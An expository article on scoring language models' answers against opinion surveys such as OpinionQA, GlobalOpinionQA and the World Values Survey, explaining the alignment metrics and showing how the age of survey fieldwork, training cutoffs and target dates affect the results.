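# Old survey data in evaluations of language models' values

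## How models are scored against surveys, and why the survey's date matters

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. People ask these programs about abortion, gun laws and immigration, where no answer is correct and most answers lean one way or another. To measure that lean, researchers give the model multiple-choice questions from an opinion survey and compare its answers with those of the people who took the survey.

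Two datasets from 2023 set the pattern for this work. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, ran between 2017 and 2021. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA. Of its 2,556 questions, 2,203 come from Pew's international surveys and 353 from wave 7 (the seventh round) of the World Values Survey.

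OpinionQA's human answers have stayed the same while language models have changed enormously. Researchers still use the dataset. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (October 2026) takes its test questions from it. Anyone who runs a new model through the full dataset today compares the model's answers about driverless vehicles with what Americans thought in May 2017.

### From a survey question to a score

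Several thousand people answer each Pew poll. The researcher calculates the share who chose each option, using Pew's weights to correct for groups that the sample over- or under-represents. These shares form the reference distribution against which the researcher scores the model.

OpinionQA uses token probabilities as the model's equivalent of the shares of survey respondents who chose each answer. At each step a model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, so a researcher can show it a question with options labelled A to D and read off the probabilities of the four letters. Santurkar and colleagues give the example of a question about how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 assigned the four letters log probabilities of −0.6, −0.8, −13.4 and −14.8. Converted to ordinary probabilities and rescaled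 to add up to one, these are 55% for "a great deal", 45% for "a fair amount" and almost zero for the other two.

OpinionQA then measures how far apart the two distributions are using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one into the other. Work is the share of answers moved times the number of steps they move along the scale. Suppose the public had split 40/30/20/10 on the gun question. The quickest way to find the distance is to add up each distribution's shares from the top and compare the running totals.

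| Answer | Public (invented) | Model | Public, running total | Model, running total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 40% | 55% | 40 | 55 | 15 |
| A fair amount | 30% | 45% | 70 | 100 | 30 |
| Not too much | 20% | 0% | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| Not at all | 10% | 0% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The differences sum to 55 percentage points, a distance of 0.55 steps. The largest possible distance on a four-point scale is three steps, when everyone sits at one end and the model at the other. Dividing by three gives 0.18, and subtracting that from one gives an alignment score of 0.82 for this question. The full formula averages over all the questions in a set Q:

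$$\text{Alignment} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{WD(D_1(q), D_2(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

Here D₁ and D₂ are the two distributions, WD is the Wasserstein distance and N is the number of ordered answers. Refusals have no place on the scale, so Santurkar and colleagues leave them out of the distance calculation and compare them separately. They place a final option such as "neither" in the middle of the scale.

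This distance was chosen because it accounts for the order of the answer options. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is more accurate than one that answers "not at all", but many common measures would treat the two as equally wrong.

GlobalOpinionQA uses one of those measures, the Jensen-Shannon distance, and its score is one minus that distance. The distance is calculated by averaging the two distributions, measuring how much information is lost when that average is used to describe each one, and taking the square root of the mean loss. Identical distributions have a distance of 0, and distributions with no answer in common have a distance of 1 if the logarithms are base 2. On the invented gun example, the score is 0.59, where OpinionQA's formula gave 0.82. Scores from the two datasets are therefore not comparable, and neither score is a percentage.

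Misalignment is one minus the alignment score. It measures distance from surveyed opinion, which isn't necessarily a fault. Santurkar and colleagues call their dataset a probe rather than a benchmark because it may not be desirable for a model to match the American public's opinions exactly.

A model can also score high without any information about Americans' views on guns. In the example above, a model that gave each of the four answers 25% would score 0.83, slightly more than text-davinci-003.

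### What the 2023 studies found

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. On most topics, the models agreed with the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Each of the 60 demographic groups in the data was closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Training on human feedback, which developers use to make models more helpful, seemed to reduce agreement further. Ada, the smallest model, had no such training and scored 0.822 for agreement with political moderates, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.705. Part of the reason is that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, whereas people within real groups disagree with each other.

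Durmus and colleagues tested one Anthropic model, whose answers were closest to those of people in the USA, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. It too was overconfident. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, though 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians had chosen it.

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) applied OpinionQA's formula to wave 7 of the World Values Survey and still found the country pattern. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was closest to the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) and furthest from Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). GPT-5 had the highest average across all countries, 0.862.

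Researchers often interpret small gaps in such results. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports scores for GPT-4.1 of 0.709 against Democrats and 0.662 against Republicans, a difference of less than 0.05. If public opinion has moved by a few hundredths on the same scale since people answered the survey, that change is about as large as the partisan lean the study was designed to detect.

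### What a low score can mean

A low score may mean that the model misrepresents people, that people have changed their minds since the survey, or that the measurement is faulty. A reader cannot tell which from the score alone.

*Changed opinion* is easiest to see on a fast-moving subject. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) had language models answer a media survey in the roles of invented Koreans. The panel run on Google's Gemini overstated the use of AI by 26.2 percentage points against the 2024 survey, but the same answers overstated it by only 7.3 points against the 2025 survey. Little can be generalised from this, because AI use is a behaviour rather than an opinion, and few behaviours have spread so fast. When the researchers generated new answers to the 2025 questionnaire, the Gemini panel understated the use of short-form content by 69 points, an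 error that a change of survey year is unlikely to explain.

An old survey can also give a model a higher score than a current survey would, if public opinion has moved away from the model's position since the fieldwork.

There is worrying evidence of faulty measurement. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models and found that the models favoured whichever answer was labelled A. When the researchers shuffled the order of the answers and averaged the results, the responses moved towards an even split whatever the question. This suggests that a model seems to best represent whichever group's answers are closest to an even split, and that the model's opinions have little to do with the match. Santurkar and colleagues had repeated their analysis with the answers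 in different orders and reported that their results held, but that check does not rule out the even-split explanation.

The models in that study go up to GPT-4, but a study that included newer ones also found unstable answers. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten questions about values. In 49 of 117 cases, the noise from random sampling and from rewording the prompt was larger than the spread between models. For one model, changing only the tone of the prompt shifted its position on a map of world cultures by about as much as the distance between actual countries.

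A model's score also depends on how researchers obtain its distribution of answers. They can read token probabilities, ask the same question many times and count the answers, or ask the model to state percentages. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that token probabilities closely track repeated answers on World Values Survey questions. Stated percentages can give very different results. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked models to match the views of particular groups and measured the error as half the sum of the differences between the model's and the group's shares for each option. GPT-4's error was 0.229 when it stated percentages and 0.550 by token probabilities. The latter is worse than the 0.363 produced by giving every option an equal share.

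### Default answers and predictions

Much of that difference arises because some methods tend to elicit a model's default answer and others its prediction of how some public would reply. A default answer is the model's reply to a survey question that mentions no particular public.

In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) make a closely related distinction between answering as a survey participant and estimating the public's percentages. They used 59 economic questions that Pew asked in September 2019. The 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo, an open model, was better at answering as a participant before its developers tuned it into an assistant, with an average error of 0.274 before tuning and 0.427 after. The tuned version was better at estimating percentages, with an average error of 0.185, compared with 0.223 before tuning. Claude Opus 4.6, which they tested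 only on estimating, had an average error of 0.142.

Some published scores could reflect either a model's own opinions or its guesses about what people think. Liu and colleagues asked models for percentages in prompts that named no country, and treated the answers as the models' opinions, but the percentages could equally be guesses about people in general. When they told GPT-5 to answer as someone from China, its score against Chinese opinion rose from 0.835 to 0.895, so the model had information about China that it did not use in its default answers.

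The age of the survey affects default answers and predictions differently. A default answer is not tied to a date, so a 2017 survey cannot prove it wrong. The survey can only measure how far the answer is from public opinion in 2017. Whether that distance matters depends on the target date, which is the date whose public opinion the evaluator wants to compare the model with. If the evaluator cares about the people using the model now, every change in opinion since the fieldwork distorts the score.

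A prediction about public opinion is a factual claim that needs a date. If the prompt names the year of the survey, the prediction should be scored against that survey, however old it is. If the prompt names no year, a model that gives a good estimate of current opinion loses marks where opinion has changed since the survey.

Old surveys can also make predictions look better than they are, because the results may have been in the training data. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) expresses a model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would be equally accurate on average. Across 961 older questions, some of them from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 23 respondents and GPT-6 Astra 21. On the 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running and much-cited American study, Claude Fable 5.2 was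 worth 345. Bang and colleagues suspect memorisation, which is hard to doubt because the same model was worth between 13 and 79 respondents on the other six survey programmes.

Naming the survey's year does not reliably solve the problem. In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) asked six models to predict a country's answers to the same question in an earlier and a later year. Where opinion had moved appreciably, both predictions were closer to the real answers from a single year in 80 to 87% of cases. Grief-Albert and colleagues list the problem among the limits of their study, since their models were trained on text up to 2024 or 2025 but tested against a 2019 survey. They leave open whether a model reproduces the opinions of one period or a blend of several.

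To find out how much of a low score the survey's age could explain, an evaluator must first calculate the age gap. This is the time between the survey's fieldwork (not its publication) and the model's training cutoff, after which little or no text entered the model's pretraining data. The evaluator then measures the opinion shift, which is the distance between a population's answers to the same question at two dates, on the same scale as the misalignment, and calculates what share of the misalignment the shift could account for. A separate test, comparing the model with older and newer waves of the same survey, is needed to determine whether the shift does account for that share, and the result should guide any correction.

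## Dating the human answers

Researchers usually cite a survey dataset by the year its paper came out. OpinionQA came out in 2023, but the average question in it dates from January 2019. GlobalOpinionQA, also from 2023, contains a question that Pew asked before the invasion of Iraq. An evaluator who wants to know how old the human answers are has to look up when each question was asked, because both datasets combine many surveys.

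### OpinionQA, poll by poll

OpinionQA is easy to date because all of its questions come from Pew's American Trends Panel, a standing group of about 10,000 people in the United States. Pew numbers each wave of the panel, and Santurkar and colleagues kept those numbers in the survey names and listed the field dates in their appendix. The last column below lists, for each poll, one later event that might have changed how people would answer.

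| Wave | Topic | Field dates | Questions | A later event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W26 | Guns | 4–18 April 2017 | 78 | Parkland school shooting, February 2018 |
| W27 | Automation and driverless vehicles | 1–15 May 2017 | 96 | First pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car, March 2018 |
| W29 | Views on gender | 14–28 September 2017 | 77 | First press reports on Harvey Weinstein, October 2017 |
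| W32 | Community types and sexual harassment | 26 February–11 March 2018 | 98 | Senate hearings on Brett Kavanaugh, September 2018 |
| W34 | Biomedical and food issues | 26 April–6 May 2018 | 67 | News of gene-edited babies in China, November 2018 |
| W36 | Gender and leadership | 19 June–2 July 2018 | 139 | First female vice president, January 2021 |
| W41 | America in 2050 | 10–23 December 2018 | 90 | Attack on the US Capitol, January 2021 |
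| W42 | Trust in science | 7–21 January 2019 | 129 | Covid-19 pandemic, from early 2020 |
| W43 | Race | 22 January–5 February 2019 | 114 | Murder of George Floyd, May 2020 |
| W45 | Misinformation | 19 February–4 March 2019 | 95 | Disputed claims about the 2020 election |
| W49 | Privacy and surveillance | 3–17 June 2019 | 98 | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 |
| W50 | Relationships and family | 25 June–8 July 2019 | 128 | Covid-19 lockdowns, spring 2020 |
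| W54 | Economic inequality | 16–29 September 2019 | 116 | Inflation above 9%, June 2022 |
| W82 | Global attitudes | 2–7 February 2021 | 104 | Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, February 2022 |
| W92 | Political views | 8–18 July 2021 | 77 | End of the federal right to abortion, June 2022 |

The question counts add up to 1,506, eight more than the 1,498 that Santurkar and colleagues give in the text of their paper. Of these questions, 1,325 (88%) come from 2017 to 2019. OpinionQA includes no polls from the 16 months between September 2019 and February 2021, so it has no answers from the first year of the pandemic.

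A poll with many questions influences the alignment score more than a poll with few, so the average date needs the same weighting:

$$\bar{t} = \frac{\sum_w n_w t_w}{\sum_w n_w}$$

Here n is the number of questions in wave w, and t is the midpoint of that wave's fieldwork, counted in days from 1 January 2019. The midpoint of the guns poll is 11 April 2017, so t is −630 and the poll's 78 questions contribute 78 × −630 = −49,140. Grouping the polls by year gives the following totals.

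| Year of fieldwork | Questions | Average distance from 1 January 2019 (days) | Questions × days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 251 | −570 | −142,987 |
| 2018 | 394 | −187 | −73,796 |
| 2019 | 680 | +117 | +79,736 |
| 2021 | 181 | +833 | +150,760 |
| All | 1,506 | +9 | +13,713 |

The average date of the human answers is 10 January 2019. The median question comes from the same month, in the poll on trust in science. By December 2026 the average answer was almost eight years old, and the answers about guns were more than nine and a half years old.

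The eight surplus questions hardly affect the average date. Removing eight questions from the oldest or the newest poll would move it by five days at most, and giving all 15 polls equal weight moves it only to 28 December 2018. The choice of questions matters more, since leaving out the two polls from 2021 moves the average back to September 2018. Santurkar and colleagues used a subset of 500 questions, on which demographic groups often disagree, to test whether models could imitate particular groups. Any such subset has its own average date, which a study using it should calculate.

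### Events after each poll

The average date is of little use to someone interested in a single subject. Pew finished its poll on gender on 28 September 2017, one week before the *New York Times* published its first report on Harvey Weinstein. Its poll on race was more than a year before the murder of George Floyd, and its poll on trust in science was a year before most Americans had heard of COVID-19. An evaluator who finds that a new model disagrees with "the public" on one of these subjects is comparing it with people who answered before the events that most shaped the later debate.

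None of this proves that opinion changed, since some events move the polls only briefly and others not at all. The last column of the table is a guide to which questions most urgently need a newer poll, but only a newer poll can show whether the old answers still hold.

OpinionQA's topic labels can hide when people answered the questions. Santurkar and colleagues sorted the questions into 23 broad topics and 40 narrower ones, regardless of which poll they came from. Both W26 and W92 include questions about guns, for example, so a model's score on guns can average over answers from April 2017 and July 2021, before and after the Parkland shooting. To date such a score, an evaluator can look up the wave of each question in the topic and repeat the weighted average for those questions alone.

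Pew has also changed how it recruits its panel. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* for a June 2026 poll explains that the center phoned random numbers until 2018, when it switched to mailing invitations to random addresses. The three 2017 polls, with their 251 questions, therefore reached only people recruited by phone. Weighting should remove much of the difference, but a 2017 poll and a recent one still differ in recruitment method as well as date.

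### The missing years in GlobalOpinionQA

GlobalOpinionQA is much harder to date. Durmus and colleagues describe in their appendix how Pew designs and supervises its international surveys, but they do not list the survey years for their 2,203 Pew questions. They acknowledge as a limitation that opinions and values keep changing.

The released data have no column for the survey's year or wave. Anthropic's *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA* (2023) lists four columns: the question, the answer options, the percentages for each country and the source, which is either "GAS", for Pew's Global Attitudes Survey, or "WVS", for the World Values Survey.

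Pew records the years of its surveys. The methodology for its 2025 international survey gives details country by country, and the Canadian entry opens with the year, the name of the survey and the sample design (Pew Research Center, 2025). The years must have been lost when the researchers compiled GlobalOpinionQA.

A reader can date some questions from their wording. The released file, *llm global opinions*, includes the following examples.

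| Subject of the question | Where Pew asked it | Possible dates |
|---|---|---|
| Joining a "possible war with Iraq" to end Saddam Hussein's rule | Eight countries, including the United States | Before the invasion of March 2003 |
| Prime Minister Naoto Kan's response to the earthquake and tsunami | Japan | March to September 2011 |
| The influence of acting president Oleksandr Turchynov | Ukraine | February to June 2014 |
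| Whether more international cooperation would have reduced coronavirus cases | 13 countries, including Britain and Japan | 2020 or later |

The Pew questions therefore span at least 17 years, and the oldest are much older than those in OpinionQA. To score well on one of them, a model trained on text up to 2025 has to answer as though the Iraq war had not yet begun, so a low score on that question is very weak evidence about the model's values.

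Most questions contain no such clue, and for these the user needs outside records. For example, GlobalOpinionQA includes a question about whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. *LLMs as mirrors of societal moral standards* (2024), which compares models' moral judgements with survey data, uses answers on the same subject from Pew's 2013 survey of 39 countries. 2013 is therefore a good guess for the GlobalOpinionQA answers, but they cover 40 places, so the answers from at least one place probably come from another survey.

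Questions that Pew has asked many times are even harder to date. *How does public opinion become extreme?* (2014) lists the survey seasons for several of them, with links to Pew's online question search. In seven surveys between summer 2002 and late spring 2011, Pew asked whether growing trade ties with other countries were good or bad. These surveys covered 55 countries and produced 184 sets of national results, about three per country. A user who finds the question in Pew's records therefore has several possible years to choose from, and still has to work out which year's percentages are in GlobalOpinionQA.

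The percentages can help date the answers. The file gives 0.6629 as the share of Americans in favour of joining the Iraq war and 0.3371 as the share against. These match 59/89 and 30/89 to four decimal places, which suggests that the compilers took Pew's whole-number results (59% and 30%), dropped the 11% who gave no answer and rescaled the rest to sum to one. A user can reverse this step to recover the original percentages, then look for them in Pew's published results for each candidate year. This is slow work for 2,203 questions and dozens of countries, but feasible for a small subset.

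Even then, answers to a single question may come from different years. The row on air pollution has two entries for India, labelled "current national sample" and "old national sample". In the old sample, 50% called air pollution a very big problem, compared with 44% in the current one. The row also has two entries for China. Only the current Indian sample and one of the Chinese samples include any people who gave no answer, another sign that the compilers merged results from different surveys. A comparison of countries on this question could easily use answers from different years.

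More seriously, some rows mix answers to different questions. One question asks whether overwhelming military force is the best way to defeat terrorism or whether it creates more terrorists. The row lists 19 countries, but in 14 of them nobody appears to have chosen either answer. Their percentages belong to other questions, about coronavirus cases and international cooperation. The compilers seem to have merged these questions because they all begin by asking which statement comes closer to the respondent's own views. The British, French and Japanese figures from this row also appear under a question about whether hard work leads to success.

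A model is bound to score badly against such a reference distribution. When asked about terrorism, it will put its probability on the two answers about terrorism, and both have zero probability in the British figures. Anyone who uses GlobalOpinionQA should check that the answer options in each row fit the question before calculating a score or attributing a low one to old data.

Nobody can calculate an average date for GlobalOpinionQA from the released file, though this is possible for OpinionQA. An evaluator who wants to study the effect of the answers' age should keep only the rows with a year that outside records confirm, and report how many remain.

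### Why "wave 7" is not one date

The other 353 questions in GlobalOpinionQA come from wave 7 of the World Values Survey, which researchers commonly label "2017–2022". Pew tries to interview people in all countries at about the same time to limit the effect of news events on the results. In the World Values Survey, national teams conduct interviews in different years, although each country must question at least 1,200 adults and meet common standards for sampling, translation and data checks.

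The survey's own data files record the year for each respondent. Some examples show the spread.

| Year of interviews | Countries |
|---|---|
| 2017 | United States, Russia |
| 2018 | Chile, China, Egypt |
| 2019 | Japan |
| 2020 | Canada, Myanmar, Ukraine |
| 2021 | Kenya, Morocco |
| 2022 | Great Britain, Netherlands |
| 2023 | India |

Some of these dates matter a great deal. Ukrainians answered before Russia's full-scale invasion, and Russians more than four years before it. People in Myanmar answered the year before the military coup of February 2021. Britons answered after the worst of the pandemic, and Americans well before it.

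A ranking of countries by their similarity to a model therefore mixes answers of different ages. In Liu and colleagues' ranking for DeepSeek-R1, the two closest countries were surveyed in 2017 (the United States) and 2018 (Chile), and the two furthest in 2018 (Egypt) and 2020 (Myanmar). Age alone cannot explain this order, because the United States has the oldest answers and the highest score. But its score is only 0.002 higher than Chile's, and a difference that small could depend on which country was surveyed first.

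The label "wave 7" also covers several versions of the data. Durmus and colleagues cite version 5.0.0 of the file, which dates from 2022 and so cannot include the 2023 interviews in India. A later study may use a newer version with more countries and also call its source "wave 7". Researchers should therefore give the wave, the file's version number, and the interview year for each country they discuss.

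Datasets built from wave 7 have the same range of interview dates. WorldValuesBench, which Zhao and colleagues released in 2024, turns the answers of individual respondents into more than 20 million test examples. In each one, a model receives some facts about a person and has to predict that person's answer to a survey question. The American answers date from 2017 and the British ones from 2022. Unless the prompt includes the year of the interview, the model has to predict answers without knowing which period they come from.

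The average date of such a dataset also depends on how a researcher draws the test examples. Drawing at random gives more weight to countries with large samples, while drawing the same number from each country weights every country's survey date equally. Two studies of the same dataset can therefore have different average dates, so the average from one can't be used for the other.

Researchers often lose the date when they simplify the data. *LLMs as mirrors of societal moral standards* combines wave 7 with Pew's 2013 survey. It keeps only the country names and the answers to eight moral questions from the Pew data, then reduces each country's answers to an average between −1 and 1. The year then appears only in the paper's text, so anyone who reuses the averages without reading it can't tell that the Pew answers were already 11 years old when the paper was published.

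### How long new answers take to arrive

Some delay between fieldwork and a usable dataset is unavoidable, but its length varies greatly between the two organisations. Pew can publish quickly. It surveyed 3,488 people for Wave 195 of the American Trends Panel from 22 to 28 June 2026 and published results about a month later. Publication took longer for Wave 187, which *Methodology* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes. Its 5,119 respondents answered between 17 and 23 February 2026, and the report on Americans and AI came out on 17 June, nearly four months later.

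A Pew report contains percentages for the whole public and for some large groups. Pew separately releases the answers of individual respondents, which researchers need to calculate results for other groups. OpinionQA provides a rough upper limit on how long that release takes. It includes individual answers from July 2021 and appeared in March 2023, so Pew must have released them within 20 months, and perhaps much sooner.

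Many evaluators do not need to wait for the individual answers. Santurkar and colleagues needed them for their 60 demographic groups, but comparing a model with the American public as a whole requires only the share of people who chose each option. GlobalOpinionQA reports answers only as national percentages. An evaluator can therefore update the reference distribution for a question as soon as Pew publishes the full results for it.

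Even a new poll relies on some older data. Pew weighted the June 2026 answers to match the American population, using Census Bureau data from 2024, religious and party affiliation from a 2025 survey, and turnout and votes from the 2024 election. If the population has changed since then, the weights are out of date, but this is a much smaller problem than using answers from 2017.

The World Values Survey takes years to publish its data. It released the first combined file for wave 7 in 2020, three years after the American interviews, and version 5.0.0 in 2022. This is partly because the data needs so much checking. According to Durmus and colleagues, the organisers examine each country's data for contradictions, missing answers and unreliable respondents, compare the sample with what they expected, and collect full documentation. A broad comparison is then possible only after more than the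 first few countries have finished.

Wave 8 will eventually replace these answers. The World Values Survey planned the wave 8 interviews for 2024 to 2026 but had not released the data by October 2026. Until it does, its most recent American answers date from 2017, so a study that uses them in late 2026 compares a model with nine-year-old opinions. Wave 8 will probably have the same spread of interview years as wave 7, so evaluators will still need to look up each country's date.

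Much newer survey data exists for American opinion. Pew has started about a hundred waves since the last one in OpinionQA, going from wave 92 in July 2021 to wave 195 in June 2026. Most of the questions in these waves are not in OpinionQA, and Pew may have reworded others. But if Pew has repeated a question in the same form, an evaluator can replace the old reference distribution or measure how far opinion has moved.

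## Dating the model and calculating the gap in published studies

To calculate an age gap, an evaluator also has to date the model, and a model has more than one date. According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-5's training data ends in September 2024. OpenAI released the model on 7 August 2025. People kept using it after that, often with web search that could find pages written the same day. The American answers in wave 7 of the World Values Survey, from 2017, are about seven years older than GPT-5's training cutoff and nine years older than a conversation in December 2026.

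### Which dates affect a model's opinions

Developers usually publish a model's training cutoff in its model card (a short technical description) or in their documentation for programmers. Models released together can have different cutoffs. Meta's model card for Llama 3 lists March 2023 for the 8-billion-parameter version and December 2023 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Some models, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5, have no published cutoff. For these, the release date is the latest possible cutoff, because a model cannot have learned from text written after its release.

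The cutoff is the latest date that the pretraining text could reflect, and much of the text is far older. Suppose a model's text about gun laws came in equal amounts from each year from 2015 through 2024. The cutoff would be the end of 2024, but the average date would be the end of 2019, only a year after the average date of the answers in OpinionQA.

Training data also covers the last few months before a cutoff thinly, since people keep writing about events for years afterwards. This is why Anthropic lists two dates for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data runs to July 2025, but Anthropic describes the model's knowledge as reliable only up to January 2025.

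An evaluator can estimate how current a model is on one subject by turning off web search and asking about dated events in chronological order until the answers become unreliable. This dates the model's knowledge, but not necessarily its opinions. A model may describe a court ruling on abortion accurately and still give the answers about abortion that were common before the ruling.

After pretraining, developers train a model further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies, and this material can be newer than the pretraining data. Meta's model card for Llama 2 lists a pretraining cutoff of September 2022 but some tuning data from as late as July 2023. Liu and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that human feedback pulls models towards recent opinion because most of it comes from people working now.

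There is good evidence that a model's answers can change while its cutoff stays the same. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put all 1,506 OpinionQA questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI listed September 2021 as the cutoff for all four. GPT-3.5 answered almost every question both times, but 27% of its answers changed between March and June. Running the same version twice changed only 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's, so chance explains little of the difference.

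GPT-4 also answered fewer of the questions over time, from 97.6% in March to 22.1% in June, when it often replied that it had no personal opinions. An evaluator who used only the June answers could score about 330 questions.

Later training does not always give a model newer opinions. Some researchers train models on old surveys to make them better at representing different cultures. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) trained six models on answers from wave 7, and *ACE-Align* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did the same with Llama 3.1. Meta gives December 2023 as the cutoff for Llama 3.1, so both projects took a model already trained on text from 2023 and trained it further on answers that Americans gave in 2017.

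The same problem can arise with other training data. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested OpinionGPT, a set of models that other researchers had trained on Reddit posts by particular groups, such as Germans or older people. The opinions in those models depend partly on when people wrote the posts. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* describes training Qwen2.5 models from 2024 on human preference data from 2022, which did not systematically improve their accuracy. An evaluator therefore needs the date of the data used in later training, but developers rarely publish it.

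A model's release date helps to identify its version, though it has no effect on the model's opinions. Liu and colleagues give exact names for most of their models, such as gpt-4-0613 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, in which the last four digits are a month and a day. The name "GPT-4" alone could refer to any of several versions, and Chen and colleagues showed how much two of them can differ.

The date of use also matters when a model can search the web, because it can base its answer on a poll published that morning or even find the survey that the evaluator is using to score it. Evaluators should therefore record when they ran each test and whether search was on. *GPT-4's One-Dimensional Mapping of Morality* (2024) reports asking ChatGPT in October 2023 to estimate the average answers to 18 moral questions in 63 countries. OpenAI has since replaced the version used, so the month is now the best clue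 to which one it was.

### Choosing a target date

The age gap is measured from the survey date to the model's training cutoff, but the evaluator may care about public opinion at some other time. The table shows how much the gap for GPT-5 changes with the end date chosen, using human answers from OpinionQA, whose average date is 10 January 2019.

| Target date | Date for GPT-5 | Years after the average answer | Question it suits |
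|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | January 2019 | 0 | Can the model reproduce what people thought then? |
| Training cutoff | 30 September 2024 | 5.7 | Did training reproduce the opinions of its time? |
| Release | 7 August 2025 | 6.6 | Did the developer release a model that matched the public? |
| Day of use | 5 December 2026, for example | 7.9 | Does the model match the public today? |

*Fieldwork* is the only target date for which an old survey needs no correction. It suits historical research and predictions that name a year, but a high score doesn't show whether the model resembles the public now.

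*The training cutoff* is the fairest date for judging a training method, because a model can't learn opinions expressed after it. But models with different cutoffs have to be compared with different polls. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-4o, so a fair comparison with GPT-5, whose cutoff is about a year later, would need one poll from autumn 2023 and another from autumn 2024.

*The release date* is a good choice for anyone who holds the developer responsible for the model's opinions, since the developer could have checked those opinions against the latest polls before releasing the model. The release date is also public, even when the training cutoff is not.

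*The day of use* matters most to the people who read the model's answers. It is also the most expensive choice, because public opinion can move away from a model that hasn't changed, so the evaluator needs new polls for as long as people use the model. Most countries in the World Values Survey have no such polls. An evaluator who is concerned about today's users but measures the gap only to the cutoff will underestimate it by leaving out the time since training ended.

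The choice of target date also affects comparisons with age groups. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* prompts the model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a woman aged 18 to 24. Americans who were in that age group in 2017 are about 27 to 33 in 2026. The comparison is sound if the target date is 2017, but if it is 2026, the evaluator is comparing the model's imitation of a young woman with survey answers from women who are now about 30.

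Liu and colleagues assume that models should reflect contemporary opinion because people's thinking changes with historical conditions. There is a good case for this, since people ask models about issues that are being decided now, and a model that presented the attitudes of 20 years ago as normal would mislead them. But the survey they use only partly meets their own standard, because its American answers were already eight years old when OpenAI released GPT-5.

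Santurkar and colleagues, who regard OpinionQA as a probe, warn against optimising models to score well on it. A majority can be prejudiced or wrong about the facts. The age of the data strengthens the warning, since a developer who optimised for OpinionQA in 2026 would be training a model to agree with Americans of 2019.

Zhang and colleagues found another drawback of optimising for a survey. Training on wave 7 raised their models' alignment by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, on a different measure from OpinionQA's. But the models then gave nearly the same answers whichever culture they were imitating. On a measure of how much answers differ between cultures, real respondents scored 37.9 and every retrained model scored below 11.

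The two positions are compatible, because an evaluator can treat a survey as a probe and still want an up-to-date one, but a low score means something different under each. If models ought to reflect contemporary opinion, a low score against contemporary answers is a fault, and evaluators can use a 2019 survey to detect it only where opinion has hardly changed. If the survey is a probe, the score describes how closely the model's answers match the respondents', and an old survey is still useful as long as the evaluator writes "Americans in 2019" and not just "Americans".

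### The gap in eight studies

Twelve years after Pew's 2013 survey of moral attitudes, researchers were still comparing language models with its human answers. *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* did so in 2023, *LLMs as mirrors of societal moral standards* in 2024, and two studies from Utrecht University in 2025. The first Utrecht study, *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025), included recent models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025), published a month later, tested only old or very small models, such as GPT-2.

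The next table gives the age gap for these two studies and six others. The cutoffs come from the developers' documents. Where a study tested several models, the table shows one of the newest with a published cutoff. For wave 7, the gap starts in 2017, when Americans answered the survey.

| Study | Human answers | Model | Training cutoff | Age gap (years) | Fieldwork to publication (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
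| Santurkar and colleagues, March 2023 | OpinionQA, average January 2019 | text-davinci-003 | June 2021 | 2½ | 4 |
| Durmus and colleagues, June 2023 | Wave 7, 2017 | An Anthropic model | Not stated | Under 6 | 6 |
| Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, June 2025 | Pew, spring 2013 | Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | 10½ | 12 |
| Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, July 2025 | Pew, spring 2013 | OPT-125M | September 2021 | 8½ | 12 |
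| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Wave 7, 2017 | GPT-5 | September 2024 | 7 | 8 |
| Williams and colleagues, January 2026 | Wave 7, 2017 | Phi-3-mini | October 2023 | 6 | 9 |
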